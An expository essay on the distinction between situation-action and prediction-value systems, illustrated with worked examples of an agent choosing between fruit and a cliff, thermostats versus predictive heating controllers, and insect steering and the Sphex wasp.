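# Situation-action and prediction-value systems

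## Two ways for a system to select an action

A situation-action system selects an action by matching its present situation to a stored response. A prediction-value system predicts what each available action would lead to, evaluates those results, and takes the action with the best prospects. The AI researcher Gary Drescher drew this distinction, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized it in his writing on free will. The distinction applies to anything that acts on its surroundings, from thermostats and insects to people and chess programs.

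The two kinds of system often select the same action, but in different ways. Suppose two drivers brake when the car ahead slows down. One does so because she always brakes when she sees brake lights, while the other foresees a collision and would rather avoid it. Their actions can differ when hard braking is the wrong response. On sheet ice, the second driver may foresee that braking hard would cause a skid, if he knows about ice, while the first brakes as usual.

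### The definitions in symbols

Let s stand for a situation, a for an action and o for an outcome. A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A situation-action system stores a policy, written π, and acts by looking up the entry for the situation it is in:

a = π(s)

When the system acts, it only performs the lookup. It makes no forecast, and nothing in it needs to represent the action's result. Textbooks call a single entry a condition–action rule. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course notes, gives an example from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig of a rule that starts the brakes whenever the car in front is braking. A program made of such rules repeatedly observes the world, checks which condition matches, and carries out the action attached to it.

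A prediction-value system needs more equipment. It has an *outcome model*, P(o | s, a), which gives the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a in situation s, and it has a value V(o) for each outcome. When it acts, it computes a number for every available action,

EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) × V(o)

and takes the action with the highest number. The sum is the action's *expected value*. Each possible outcome contributes its value, scaled down by its probability.

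If its outcome model and values are fixed, a prediction-value system also yields one action for every situation, and an outside observer could list these actions and correctly call the list a policy in the mathematical sense. The two definitions therefore concern the process that produces the action, not which actions go with which situations. The first system looks the action up, while the second calculates it by way of outcomes. Watching a system in its usual surroundings may therefore reveal nothing about which kind it is.

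### Where the terms come from

Before these terms existed, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, drew much the same contrast between two forms of rule in his theory of mind. *Instinctive Reactions*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), starts with "If–Do" rules, such as a rule to brush away anything that touches the skin. Minsky suggests that animals are born with some of these rules because newborns must do many things without prior experience. He then describes problems with such rules. Most have exceptions, and some of the exceptions have their own exceptions. Several rules may match one situation, so the system needs a way to choose among them, perhaps a fixed order of priority or a preference for whichever rule worked most recently. And a rule to eat whenever food is in sight would keep an animal eating even when it wasn't hungry, so the condition has to include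 hunger as well.

A situation-action system can respond to its own needs if the conditions of its rules include those needs. The fact that an animal stops eating when it is full therefore does not show that it predicts anything.

For harder problems, Minsky adds a third part to the rule, the expected result, which makes it an "If–Do–Then" rule. *Deliberation* explains that a system can look several steps ahead by chaining such rules, matching the Then of one to the If of the next. *Prediction Machines*, also from the book, sketches a device called Seer that does this. When Seer considers doing X in situation A, it replaces its description of A with a description of B, the result that its rule predicts. Meanwhile, it has to suppress its perception of A, which would overwrite the imagined B, and hold off on doing X, since another action may turn out better. Minsky dates the scheme to his 1953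 doctoral thesis. To choose an action, Seer also has to compare the imagined results, which requires values as well as predictions.

Drescher (1980), in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.*, proposed a model of how intelligence develops in infants, following the psychologist Jean Piaget. Its basic unit, the schema, asserts that a given action turns one partial state of the world into another, so it is effectively an If–Do–Then rule. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), published as a book by MIT Press in 1991, describes a program that learns such schemas while controlling a simulated robot. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt the program from the published description. His account includes both parts of a prediction-value system. The schemas predict the result of an action in the current situation, and a quantitative measure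 of how desirable each state is gives the program something to aim for.

Dennett took up the distinction in his book *Freedom Evolves* (2003). In "Pulling Our Own Strings", a *Reason* interview about the book, he credits Drescher with the phrase "choice machine" and with the contrast between choice machines and "situation-action machines". He compares a situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in his wallet. When an important decision comes up, the person finds the condition that fits and does what the rule prescribes, without knowing why. A choice machine surveys its options, predicts what each would bring, and selects one according to how much it values or disvalues the result. The MIT Press page for *Made-Up Minds* lists Drescher as a former visiting fellow at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, which Dennett directed, so Dennett had good access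 to Drescher's thinking.

The magazine's review of *Freedom Evolves* classifies amoebas, birds and most other animals as situation-action machines, with a more or less fixed repertoire from natural selection, and people as choice machines because they generate their own reasons for acting. This requirement is too strict. By definition, a choice machine needs only an outcome model and values, and a system could have both without being able to give or weigh reasons. Which animals qualify has to be settled by experiment, and the experiments on rats count against limiting the category to people.

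Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) uses both terms in a section heading, "Pursuing Goals: Situation-Action versus Prediction-Value Machinery". The distinction must be older, since Dennett had credited Drescher with it three years earlier. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Tom Clark quotes in his 2006 review, Drescher defines choice as a mechanical process in which an agent goes through statements about what would be true if it acted in various ways, then picks among those hypothetical states according to its preferences. "Choice machine" and "prediction-value system" therefore mean much the same thing, though the second term names the parts.

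In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Drescher (2009) calls the link between an action and what would follow from it the "would be-if" relation. He leaves its exact nature open, which exposes an ambiguity in the formula above. P(o | s, a) could mean the probability that the action causes the outcome, or the probability of finding the outcome given that the system takes the action, whether or not the action causes it.

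Drescher's test case is Newcomb's Problem. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. If we read the formula as "what you would find", it gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for the closed box alone and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 for both. If we read it as "what you would cause", taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because nothing you do now alters the contents. Drescher argues for taking the one box, but says he has no complete theory of the relation that would make this the right answer. He acknowledges that many people think taking both is rational. The two readings give the same numbers for thermostats, rats and chess programs, because they do not ordinarily face such predictors.

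### The fruit and the cliff

The talk also gives a much simpler example, in which an agent in a virtual world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. Drescher gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. If the agent moves right, it gets the fruit, worth 10, with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. If it moves left, it will certainly fall, which is worth −100. Staying put is worth 0.

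An agent that runs the full calculation gets:

- Right: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Left: 1 × (−100) = −100
- Stay: 1 × 0 = 0

The first agent goes right. A second agent has a single stored rule, "in this situation, go right", and it goes right too. A third agent stores three numbers for this situation: 9 for right, −100 for left and 0 for staying. Each is a *cached action value*, which records how good the results of an action have been in a situation, but not what those results were. The third agent takes the action with the highest value, so it also goes right, and someone watching the three agents could not tell them apart.

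Now the fruit becomes poisonous, so that eating it is worth −20, and the agents learn this elsewhere, for example by falling ill from the same kind of fruit. The agent with the full calculation now values going right at 0.9 × (−20) = −18, so it stays put. The agent with the rule goes right, because its rule doesn't refer to fruit. The agent with cached values also goes right. Its value of 9 originally came from the fruit, but the agent no longer connects the two, so learning that the fruit is poisonous doesn't change the 9.

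The second change restores the fruit's value to 10 and swaps the agents' controls, so that the "right" command moves them left and vice versa. The scene looks the same as before. Suppose the agents had a chance to try the swapped controls on level ground, far from any cliff. The agent that does the full calculation now gets 9 for the "left" command and −100 for the "right" command, so it chooses "left" and reaches the fruit. The other two choose "right" and fall off the cliff.

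| | Stored rule | Cached action values | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds for this situation | "go right" | right 9, left −100, stay 0 | probabilities of outcomes, values of outcomes |
| Original case | right | right | right (worth 9) |
| Changed value: poisonous fruit | right, eats poison | right, eats poison | stays put (right is worth −18) |
| Changed consequence: crossed controls | right, falls | right, falls | left (worth 9) |

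The first change touches only V and the second only P. A stored policy contains neither, which is why it fails both tests.

The agent that uses the full calculation passes because it learned that the fruit was poisoned. Otherwise its V would still have been 10, and it would have eaten the fruit like the others. A fair test therefore has to give the agent this information separately from the action being tested, since an agent that samples the poisoned fruit by going right can learn to stop going right without predicting anything. Psychologists run the first test on rats, with this kind of precaution, and call it outcome devaluation.

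The situation must also look the same as before. If the poisonous fruit had a different colour, a situation-action system could pass the test by having a separate rule for that colour, so passing would prove little.

### Between the two kinds

Cached action values are hard to classify. An agent that uses them compares its actions and takes the one with the highest value, much as a prediction-value system does. But it does not predict outcomes, and the values it compares were learned from past rewards, so it fails both change tests, as the stored rule does.

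Cached values do have advantages over the rule. If the path to the right is blocked, an agent with only the rule "go right" has no alternative, whereas an agent with cached values still ranks staying put above moving toward the cliff. Minsky suggested that a system might settle conflicts by favouring the rule that worked most recently. This method is similar but cruder, because it records only one success, while a cached value summarises many trials.

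Experience can also correct cached values. A common method moves the stored number part of the way toward each new payoff. If it moves one tenth of the way each time, the value for going right after n trips to the poisoned fruit is on average −18 + 27 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below zero at the fourth trip. By then the agent has probably eaten poison three or four times. If the stored 9 is instead a plain average over a hundred earlier trips, the agent needs about fifty more trips to bring it down to zero.

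After the controls are crossed, a single fall lowers the value of the right command from 9 to 9 + 0.1 × (−100 − 9) = −1.9, so an agent that survives the fall will not choose that command again. But the left command still has its earlier value of −100. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest value will therefore stay put permanently, even though the fruit is one step away, unless something makes it try an action with a lower value.

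### What each system costs

For the fruit and the cliff, the rule takes the least storage. It needs one entry, while the cached values need three numbers, and a model that covers every action, together with a value for each outcome, needs more still. In a larger world this order can reverse. Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes an argument of Descartes to this effect. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each particular action, and that no machine could in practice hold enough of these arrangements to act in all the situations of life as people do.

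The arithmetic supports him if every situation needs its own entry. Ramstad reports that the simulated robot in Drescher's thesis work received roughly 140 on-or-off signals about its small world, which have 2¹⁴⁰ possible combinations, about a 1 followed by 42 zeros. Most of those combinations can never occur, and a rule with a broad condition covers many situations, so a real policy can be far smaller than the full table. But broad conditions bring back Minsky's exceptions. An outcome model with separate values saves space in a different way. If fruit grows in a thousand places and the agent learns that it is poisonous, it changes one number in V and its next calculation uses the new value everywhere, whereas an agent with cached values has to relearn a thousand entries.

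The rule takes much less computing time, because it needs only one match, while the full calculation needs a sum for every action. Looking ahead over several moves multiplies the work, since three actions at each of ten steps make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. Building the outcome model also takes time and memory. Drescher's original program, which learned about a simulated table-top with two movable objects, ran on more than four thousand processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer of the 1980s, and Ramstad thought that memory clearly limited its results. The program used these resources to learn its schemas as well as to act on them, so they are a poor measure of the computation needed for a single choice, but they do show that even a model of this small world required a lot of computing.

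The two systems are prone to different errors. A stored policy goes wrong when the environment changes. A prediction-value system goes wrong when its model or its values are mistaken, and errors accumulate along a chain of predictions. If each step of a forecast has a 0.9 chance of being right, independently of the rest, a ten-step forecast is right throughout only about 35 per cent of the time. Because a prediction-value system uses new information, false information can also mislead it. If someone falsely tells the three agents that wholesome fruit is poisonous, the one that calculates goes hungry, while the two that ignored the true warning ignore this one too and eat well.

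### Compiled policies

A rule such as "go right" is good only because of facts about fruit and cliffs, and some earlier process must have fitted the rule to them. A policy is *compiled* if it stores the results of earlier selection, design, learning or planning, so that the system doesn't have to repeat them when it acts. The word comes from programming, where a compiler translates a program once and the translation then runs without the compiler.

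In the simplest case, an agent runs the full calculation once and stores only the resulting action, "right". The stored action π(s) is the one that maximises Σₒ P₀(o | s, a) × V₀(o), where P₀ and V₀ are the outcome model and the values at the time of compiling. As long as the present P and V equal P₀ and V₀, lookup and calculation agree in every situation, except where actions tie. If P or V later changes, the calculation uses the new version, while the policy still reflects P₀ and V₀.

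Evolution compiles without calculating anything. Animals vary in their inborn responses, and those whose responses work out badly leave fewer descendants. After many generations, the surviving responses look as if somebody had worked out their consequences. The formula then describes the result, not the process that produced it, and reproductive success replaces V₀, whatever the animal itself may seek.

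When a system is designed, the designer makes the forecast. An engineer who writes a rule for a machine has thought about what the machine's action will lead to and whether her customers would like it. The machine receives only the rule, so it may be the simplest kind of situation-action system even though much prediction and valuing went into its design. Dennett's wallet list could have a similar history if whoever wrote it had reasons that the man who carries it never learned.

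With practice, a person shifts from comparing predicted outcomes to following a situation-action rule. In her first week, a commuter plans her route by comparing roads and delays. By the third month, she turns left at the church out of habit. If the road closes, she can still compare routes again, which a machine with only the rule cannot do.

Drescher argues in the 2009 talk that designers who wanted agents to achieve their goals would build them to use a choice process, and that natural selection, given a large enough world, would favour such agents too. He compares choosers with agents that act at random, or that do nothing in particular because they think the future is settled anyway. Choosers do better than both, but not necessarily better than an agent with a well-compiled policy, which in a stable world gets the same results with less computation. The case for prediction depends on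 how often values and consequences change within an agent's lifetime, and on how much harm an outdated response does.

A prediction-value system also has compiled parts. It does not recompute its outcome model and values each time it acts, so both can become outdated, just as rules can. Dennett says that human values evolve through biology and upbringing before a person can take responsibility for them. Suppose an agent acquired its taste for sweetness when sweet fruit was safe, and has had no evidence of a change since. It can correctly predict that the fruit on its right will be sweet, calculate the expected values without error, and still poison itself by eating the fruit.

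## The thermostat

A thermostat keeps a room close to a chosen temperature by following a stored rule, without forecasting anything. This makes it a situation-action system, yet it behaves as if it had a goal. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have used it for decades to argue about what having a goal requires.

### Feedback without forecasts

A basic thermostat has a sensor, a *set point* (the temperature the user chooses on the dial) and a switching rule. In a mechanical thermostat, the sensor is a strip of two metals welded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm up, so the strip bends, and at a certain curvature it trips a switch. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that such a device doesn't have to represent the temperature as a number. With the set point at 20 °C, a typical switching rule turns the heater on when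 the room falls below 19 °C, turns it off when the room rises above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is.

The two-degree gap prevents rapid switching. Suppose the room gains 2 degrees an hour with the heater on and loses 1 degree an hour with it off. The room then takes one hour to warm from 19 to 21 degrees and two hours to cool back, so the heater starts once every three hours. With a gap of a tenth of a degree, it would start every nine minutes. With no gap, it would turn on and off as fast as the switch could move, and soon wear out. Because of the gap, the temperature alone doesn't determine the action. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm, so the situation the rule matches must include the switch's current position.

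Engineers call this arrangement *feedback control*. The thermostat's output changes the room's temperature, which changes the sensor's reading, which in turn changes the output. The thermostat uses negative feedback, which *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines as control by the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal.

This loop corrects errors whose causes the thermostat cannot detect. If someone opens a window and the room starts losing 2 degrees an hour instead of 1, the heater needs two hours to raise the room from 19 to 21, and the room cools back to 19 in one hour. The heater runs two thirds of the time instead of one third, and the temperature still stays between 19 and 21. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes the same behavior in a car's cruise control, which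 holds the car's speed against hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug, although it senses only speed.

Feedback of this kind can act only after an error occurs, and it works badly when its corrections are late or too strong. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it overshoots, it steers back harder from the other side, and it may swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they lift a glass of water to the mouth. In a house, a radiator stays hot for a while after the boiler stops, so the room can also overshoot the switching temperature, though by a limited amount.

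### A heater that predicts

A controller for the same room can also work as a prediction-value system. Once an hour, it predicts the temperature an hour ahead for each of its two actions, heating and staying off. In its outcome model, the room loses 1 degree in an hour and the heater adds 3 if it runs. To value each outcome, the controller squares the predicted temperature's distance from 20 degrees, adds 1 for energy if the heater runs, and puts a minus sign in front of the total. The action with the smallest total therefore has the highest value.

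The room is at 18 degrees. Heating leads to 20, at a cost of 0² + 1 = 1. Staying off leads to 17, at a cost of 3² = 9. The controller therefore heats. The thermostat also heats, because 18 is below 19.

Then the weather forecast is for an hour of sun, which will add 3 degrees. Staying off now leads to 20 degrees at a cost of 0, while heating leads to 23 at a cost of 3² + 1 = 10, so the predictive controller stays off. The thermostat turns the heater on because the room is still at 18. Its feedback limits the overshoot by switching the heater off when the room reaches 21, after 36 minutes of sun and heating together. The sun keeps warming the room, which ends the hour at 21.8 degrees, having used heat it didn't need.

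The same method works when the forecast is uncertain. If the probability of sun is p, the expected cost is 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p for heating and 9(1 − p) = 9 − 9p for leaving the heat off. Heating has the lower expected cost only if p is below 4/9, so the controller leaves the heat off at an even chance of sun.

The comparison slightly favors the predictive controller, because only the controller receives a weather forecast. An engineer could give the thermostat the forecast and add a rule to stay off whenever sun is expected. That rule would be right at 18 degrees but wrong at 15, where staying off would leave even a sunny room at 17 and heating would bring it to 20. A better rule depends on d, the number of degrees by which the unheated room would fall short of 20. Heating is better when (3 − d)² + 1 is less than d², which simplifies to d > 5/3. The controller therefore heats below 19⅓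 degrees when no sun is expected, and below 16⅓ when it is.

A thermostat with these two switching temperatures would make the same choice as the predictive controller every hour if it also acted once an hour and always received a definite forecast. It would be a compiled policy, with the result of the engineer's calculation stored in its settings.

Engineers do build predictive controllers, using a method called model predictive control. The controller usually plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from new measurements, so it uses feedback as well as prediction.

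### The rewired heater

Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room by 3 degrees an hour instead of warming it by 3. When the room is at 18, the thermostat switches the heater on. The room gets colder, which keeps the switch closed, so the heater never switches off. The feedback has changed from negative to positive, since each error now leads to an action that enlarges it. The thermostat worked only because the heater warmed the room, and that fact is not stored anywhere in the thermostat.

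At first, the predictive controller does no better than the thermostat. Its model still contains the old heater, so it predicts 20 degrees, turns the heater on and gets 14. If nothing corrects the model, it then predicts 16 with heating and 13 without, and heats again. But a controller that learns can use the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures to correct its model. Without the heater the room would have fallen to 17, so the heater's effect must have been −3. With this figure in its model, the controller predicts 10 degrees with the heater on (cost 101) and 13 with it off (cost 49), so it leaves the heater off.

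| Room at 18 °C, target 20 °C | Result of heating | Result of staying off | Thermostat | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 20 (cost 1) | 17 (cost 9) | heats | heats |
| Sun forecast | 23 (cost 10) | 20 (cost 0) | heats | stays off |
| Heater cools, old model | expects 20 (cost 1), gets 14 (cost 37) | 17 (cost 9) | heats | heats |
| Heater cools, corrected model | 14 (cost 37) | 17 (cost 9) | heats | stays off |

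The controller can also use the corrected model to decide when to run the rewired heater. On a warm day with the room at 23 degrees, it predicts 22 degrees if the heater stays off (cost 4) and 19 if the heater runs (cost 2), so it uses the heater as an air conditioner, even though nobody gave it a rule for this.

The predictive controller can also correct its model wrongly, because a failed prediction doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. *The Road to Wanting* describes a thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67 °F, and which keeps heating although the reading never changes. The predictive controller can make the same mistake if its thermometer sticks at 18 °C. After an hour of heating, it expects a reading of 20 and gets 18. If it attributes the error to the heater, it will conclude that the heater adds only 1 degree. It then predicts 18 if it heats (cost 5) and 17 if it stays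 off (cost 9), so it heats, and every later reading of 18 seems to confirm the faulty model. The house overheats just as it would with the thermostat. Staying off for an hour would have revealed the fault, since the reading would not have fallen to 17, but the controller never does this because it always predicts a lower cost for heating.

### Turning the dial

Someone might object that a thermostat does respond to a change in its goal. If the householder turns the dial from 20 to 16 while the room is at 18 and the heater is running, the heater stops at once, without any learning. The thermostat's stored rule seems to succeed here, although stored rules are supposed to fail when values change, as one did with the poisoned fruit.

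The thermostat's rule has two inputs, the temperature and the set point on the dial. It turns the heater on when the temperature is more than a degree below the set point. The rule already covers what to do at 18 degrees with the dial at 16, so turning the dial changes the thermostat's situation without changing its rule, just as opening a window does.

The predictive controller may also have a dial, and somebody has to set its target too, but it uses the number differently. The thermostat compares the target with the present temperature. The predictive controller compares it with the temperature that each action would lead to, and weighs the result against anything else that it values. If the price of energy rises so that an hour of heating costs 10, then at 18 degrees without sun, heating has a total penalty of 0² + 10 = 10 and staying off still has a penalty of 9. The predictive controller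 therefore leaves the heater off, and the room stays cool. The thermostat heats as before, because its rule does not include the price. The householder can turn down the thermostat's dial when the bill arrives, but then she is the one weighing a warm room against the money.

An engineer could give the thermostat a second dial for the price, just as he could give it a weather forecast. He would have to work out in advance how the switching temperature should depend on both dials, and any consideration he left out would have no effect.

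### Beliefs, goals and purposes

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered the three-way comparison of present state, goal and action enough to speak of purpose. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Rosenblueth and colleagues propose to classify behaviour only by how an object's output relates to its input, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in relation to some other object or event. This includes a target-seeking torpedo but excludes a clock, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and a gun, because it can just as well fire at random. Thermostats are not among the examples, but they easily meet the definition.

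The essay then divides purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback into predictive and non-predictive kinds. A cat is predictive because it runs to where the mouse is going to be. An amoeba, which follows the source it reacts to, is non-predictive, and so is the thermostat. This division is similar to the one between situation-action and prediction-value systems, but it differs because prediction in the essay's sense does not require comparing what different actions would bring about. As the essay describes it, the cat predicts the path of the mouse, and the anti-aircraft device predicted the path of the plane. A gun that aimed by a fixed rule, with the plane's predicted position as input, would be predictive in the 1943 sense and still a situation-action system. The essay also sets internal structure aside, so it cannot distinguish the predictive controller from a thermostat that stores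 the results of the same calculation.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further and ascribed beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He applies this to a thermostat like the one above, with a two-degree band in which it leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He says it has no opinion about whether the heat is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

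The philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration on behalf of the computer, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. McCarthy admitted that he made the claim partly to provoke, and that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand one. But his list of beliefs is more careful than Searle's mockery suggests, because all three concern the present state of the room and none concerns what would happen if the heater came on. So even on this generous reading, the thermostat has no outcome model.

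McCarthy's own heating system shows why that matters. When part of his house grew too hot, the controller "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. The system did not detect the failure. He wanted a system that could detect whether its actions had worked, report failures and adapt to them. The predictive controller needs the same abilities to deal with the rewired heater.

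*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the *intentional stance*, a strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance. We can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. A lectern is not a believer, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts only what we already knew it would do.

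The thermostat qualifies only as a "degenerate" case. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so its states are hardly about heat. Dennett imagines giving it, step by step, an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition the device fits fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. The additions affect what the states are about, but the device could still select its actions by rules.

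Dennett, "going along with the gag", is also willing to credit the plain thermostat with a belief that McCarthy left out, that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. This would be a belief about the consequences of an action, and the rewired heater gives a reason not to ascribe it. We would have to say that the thermostat kept believing that the heater warmed the room, however much evidence it had to the contrary. The switching rule explains the same behaviour without any such belief.

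The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose position is close to Dennett's, makes a similar complaint. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he accepts talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common, a requirement he calls the unity condition. If an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe all the facts with one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, without saying that it wants food. But if it gets food in many different ways, and the circumstances share only the fact that something it can do there will bring food, we need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern. Bennett thinks that thermostats plainly fail this condition, although he treats the matter as one of degree.

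McCarthy's partial reply was that thermostats measure and represent temperature by many different mechanisms, but the three beliefs stay the same across all of them, so ascribing the beliefs does unify something. But the switching rule is also the same across thermostats, and it can be stated without mentioning belief. The predictive controller does somewhat better by Bennett's standard. It stays off at 18 degrees when sun is due, heats at 15 despite the sun, stays off when energy is expensive, and runs a miswired heater on a hot day. No single stimulus is common to these cases, but in each one the controller takes the action that leads to the lower predicted cost.

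Whether a thermostat has a purpose depends largely on how the word is defined. It does if a purpose is a state that a system restores after disturbances, but not if a purpose is an outcome for whose sake a system selects its actions, because outcomes play no part in how a thermostat selects its actions. Neither definition implies that a thermostat can feel anything or matters morally.

### Perceptual control theory

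Perceptual control theory, a school of psychology, rejects the choice between stored responses and planning. William T. Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, argued in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* that organisms consist of many negative-feedback loops, each of which acts to keep some perceived quantity near an internal reference level. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes this loop in a driver who wants to keep to 65 miles an hour. His eyes take in the speedometer reading, something in his brain subtracts the target from it, and the difference moves his foot on the pedal, which changes the reading.

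The theory's supporters conclude from the loop that this kind of behaviour is not a response to a stimulus in the usual sense, because the driver can compensate for a headwind without perceiving it, and because what he does perceive depends on what his foot has just done. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that one-way causation, from an event to a reaction, does not apply to any system with negative feedback. The supporters also conclude that the behaviour is not planned. The driver holds his speed steady and lets the pedal vary as needed, so an observer can predict when he will arrive but not how much fuel he will burn.

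An observer who looks for one-way causes can badly misunderstand a thermostat. *The Road to Wanting* imagines a scientist who collects statistics on heated houses without knowing about thermostats. Cold weather mysteriously raises gas consumption, but neither the cold nor the burning gas seems to affect indoor temperature. Powers proposed a better method, the test of the controlled variable, in which the experimenter disturbs some quantity and sees whether the system resists the change. If the experimenter opens a window, the heater runs longer to keep the room's temperature in its band, while nothing keeps gas consumption steady. The thermostat therefore controls temperature. The test identifies this goal regardless of how the system selects its actions, so the thermostat and the predictive controller can both pass.

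A thermostat is a situation-action system because it maps a temperature, a set point and a switch position to an action without a forecast. The theorists are right that the thermostat and the room affect each other in a circle, and that a list of stimuli and responses misses this. But the circle includes the room, while the classification covers only the device, so it doesn't matter whether the device's output comes back to it as a new input. Cruise control is in the same class, because it calculates how far to open the throttle from the present error in speed, also without a forecast.

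The theory also gives an account of where set points come from. A user usually supplies them in machines, but Powers proposed that in organisms, higher loops set the reference levels of lower ones. In a fever, for example, an infection raises the body's reference temperature, so a person shivers and reaches for blankets although she is already warmer than normal. When the reference level drops back, she sweats. The higher loop can also work without forecasts, so such a hierarchy doesn't have to contain a prediction-value system, though it can have one at the top. For example, a householder going away for a week foresees an empty house and a heating bill, decides that the warmth would be wasted, and turns the thermostat down to 12. The thermostat then keeps the house at that temperature by rule.

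## Digger wasps, fly larvae and bees

Philosophers and computer scientists often use insects as examples of animals that act by stored rules, and some insects do steer by rules hardly more complicated than a thermostat's. But insects also learn, remember places and weigh options against each other, and biologists have tested whether they act on the results they expect. In most of these experiments, a situation-action system with a good memory could have behaved the same way.

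### Steering by light

The maggots of the fly *Lucilia sericata* crawl away from light. S. O. Mast tested four of them in a horizontal beam, four to six times each, and published their tracks in 1911. Every maggot wiggled but moved directly away from the lamp. In *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, Staddon explains that the wiggles help the maggot steer. As it crawls, it puts its head down alternately to the right and left. If a swing brings more light onto its receptors, further swings follow. The swings die down once its head points away from the lamp, and it crawls on in that direction. Biologists have not fully worked out the mechanism, but the maggot compares successive light readings, so it has to retain each one only briefly.

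The rule works because the side with the darker reading usually leads to a darker place. An experimenter can change this by switching on a second lamp whenever the maggot faces the darker side. Suppose the brightness is 10 where the maggot lies, 9 one step to the left and 11 one step to the right, and the second lamp adds 5 whenever the head points left. The maggot compares 9 + 5 = 14 with 11 and crawls right. There it compares 10 + 5 = 15 with 12 and crawls right again. After ten steps the brightness around it has doubled to 20, although every step followed the rule. Staddon observes that without a long-term memory, the maggot cannot discover that its situation is getting worse overall while it seems to improve from moment to moment.

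Animals with two eyes can compare both sides at once. Staddon gives a simple model for those that approach light. Let θ be the angle between the animal's heading and the direction of the lamp. The difference in light between the two eyes is then x = A sin θ, and the animal turns toward the brighter side at a rate proportional to this difference:

dθ/dt = −Bx

The constant A depends on how far apart the eyes are, and B on how fast the animal turns for a given difference. The animal stops turning when x = 0, which happens when it faces the lamp or directly away from it. If it faces away, the slightest deviation makes it turn around. An injured leg lowers B, so the animal turns more slowly but still ends up facing the lamp. Feedback gives a thermostat the same tolerance of disturbances.

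Adding a term C to the rule produces what looks like navigation, though the animal doesn't need to forecast where its path leads. If the turning rate is −Bx − C, the animal settles where sin θ = −C/AB and so keeps a constant angle to the light. With C equal to −AB/2, for example, it travels at 30 degrees to the lamp. Ants find their way back to the nest by keeping a fixed angle to the sun. Many species also allow for the sun's movement, which the model reproduces by letting C vary over 24 hours.

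If an animal that follows this rule is blinded in one eye, x stays constant under an even overhead light however far the animal turns, so it never stops turning. Moth larvae with one blinded eye do walk in circles. Bees also circle at first, but after a while they head straight for the light. Staddon attributes this to a second steering mechanism, in which a single image of the light controls the legs. Having two ways of steering makes a bee more adaptable than a maggot, but both are fixed responses to what it sees.

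### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known example of an insect stuck repeating a rule is a digger wasp. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the example became famous. Most philosophers took it from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) by Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer turned popular science writer. A female wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in.

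A policy with three entries would produce the loop. When the prey is at a distance, the wasp brings it to the threshold; when the prey has just arrived there, she inspects the burrow; and when the inspection is over and the prey is still at the threshold, she drags it in. Each time the cricket is moved away, the first entry applies again. The policy does not count inspections or predict what another one would find, so nothing in it ends the loop. Wooldridge compared the behaviour to subroutines that a computer calls when its input meets certain conditions.

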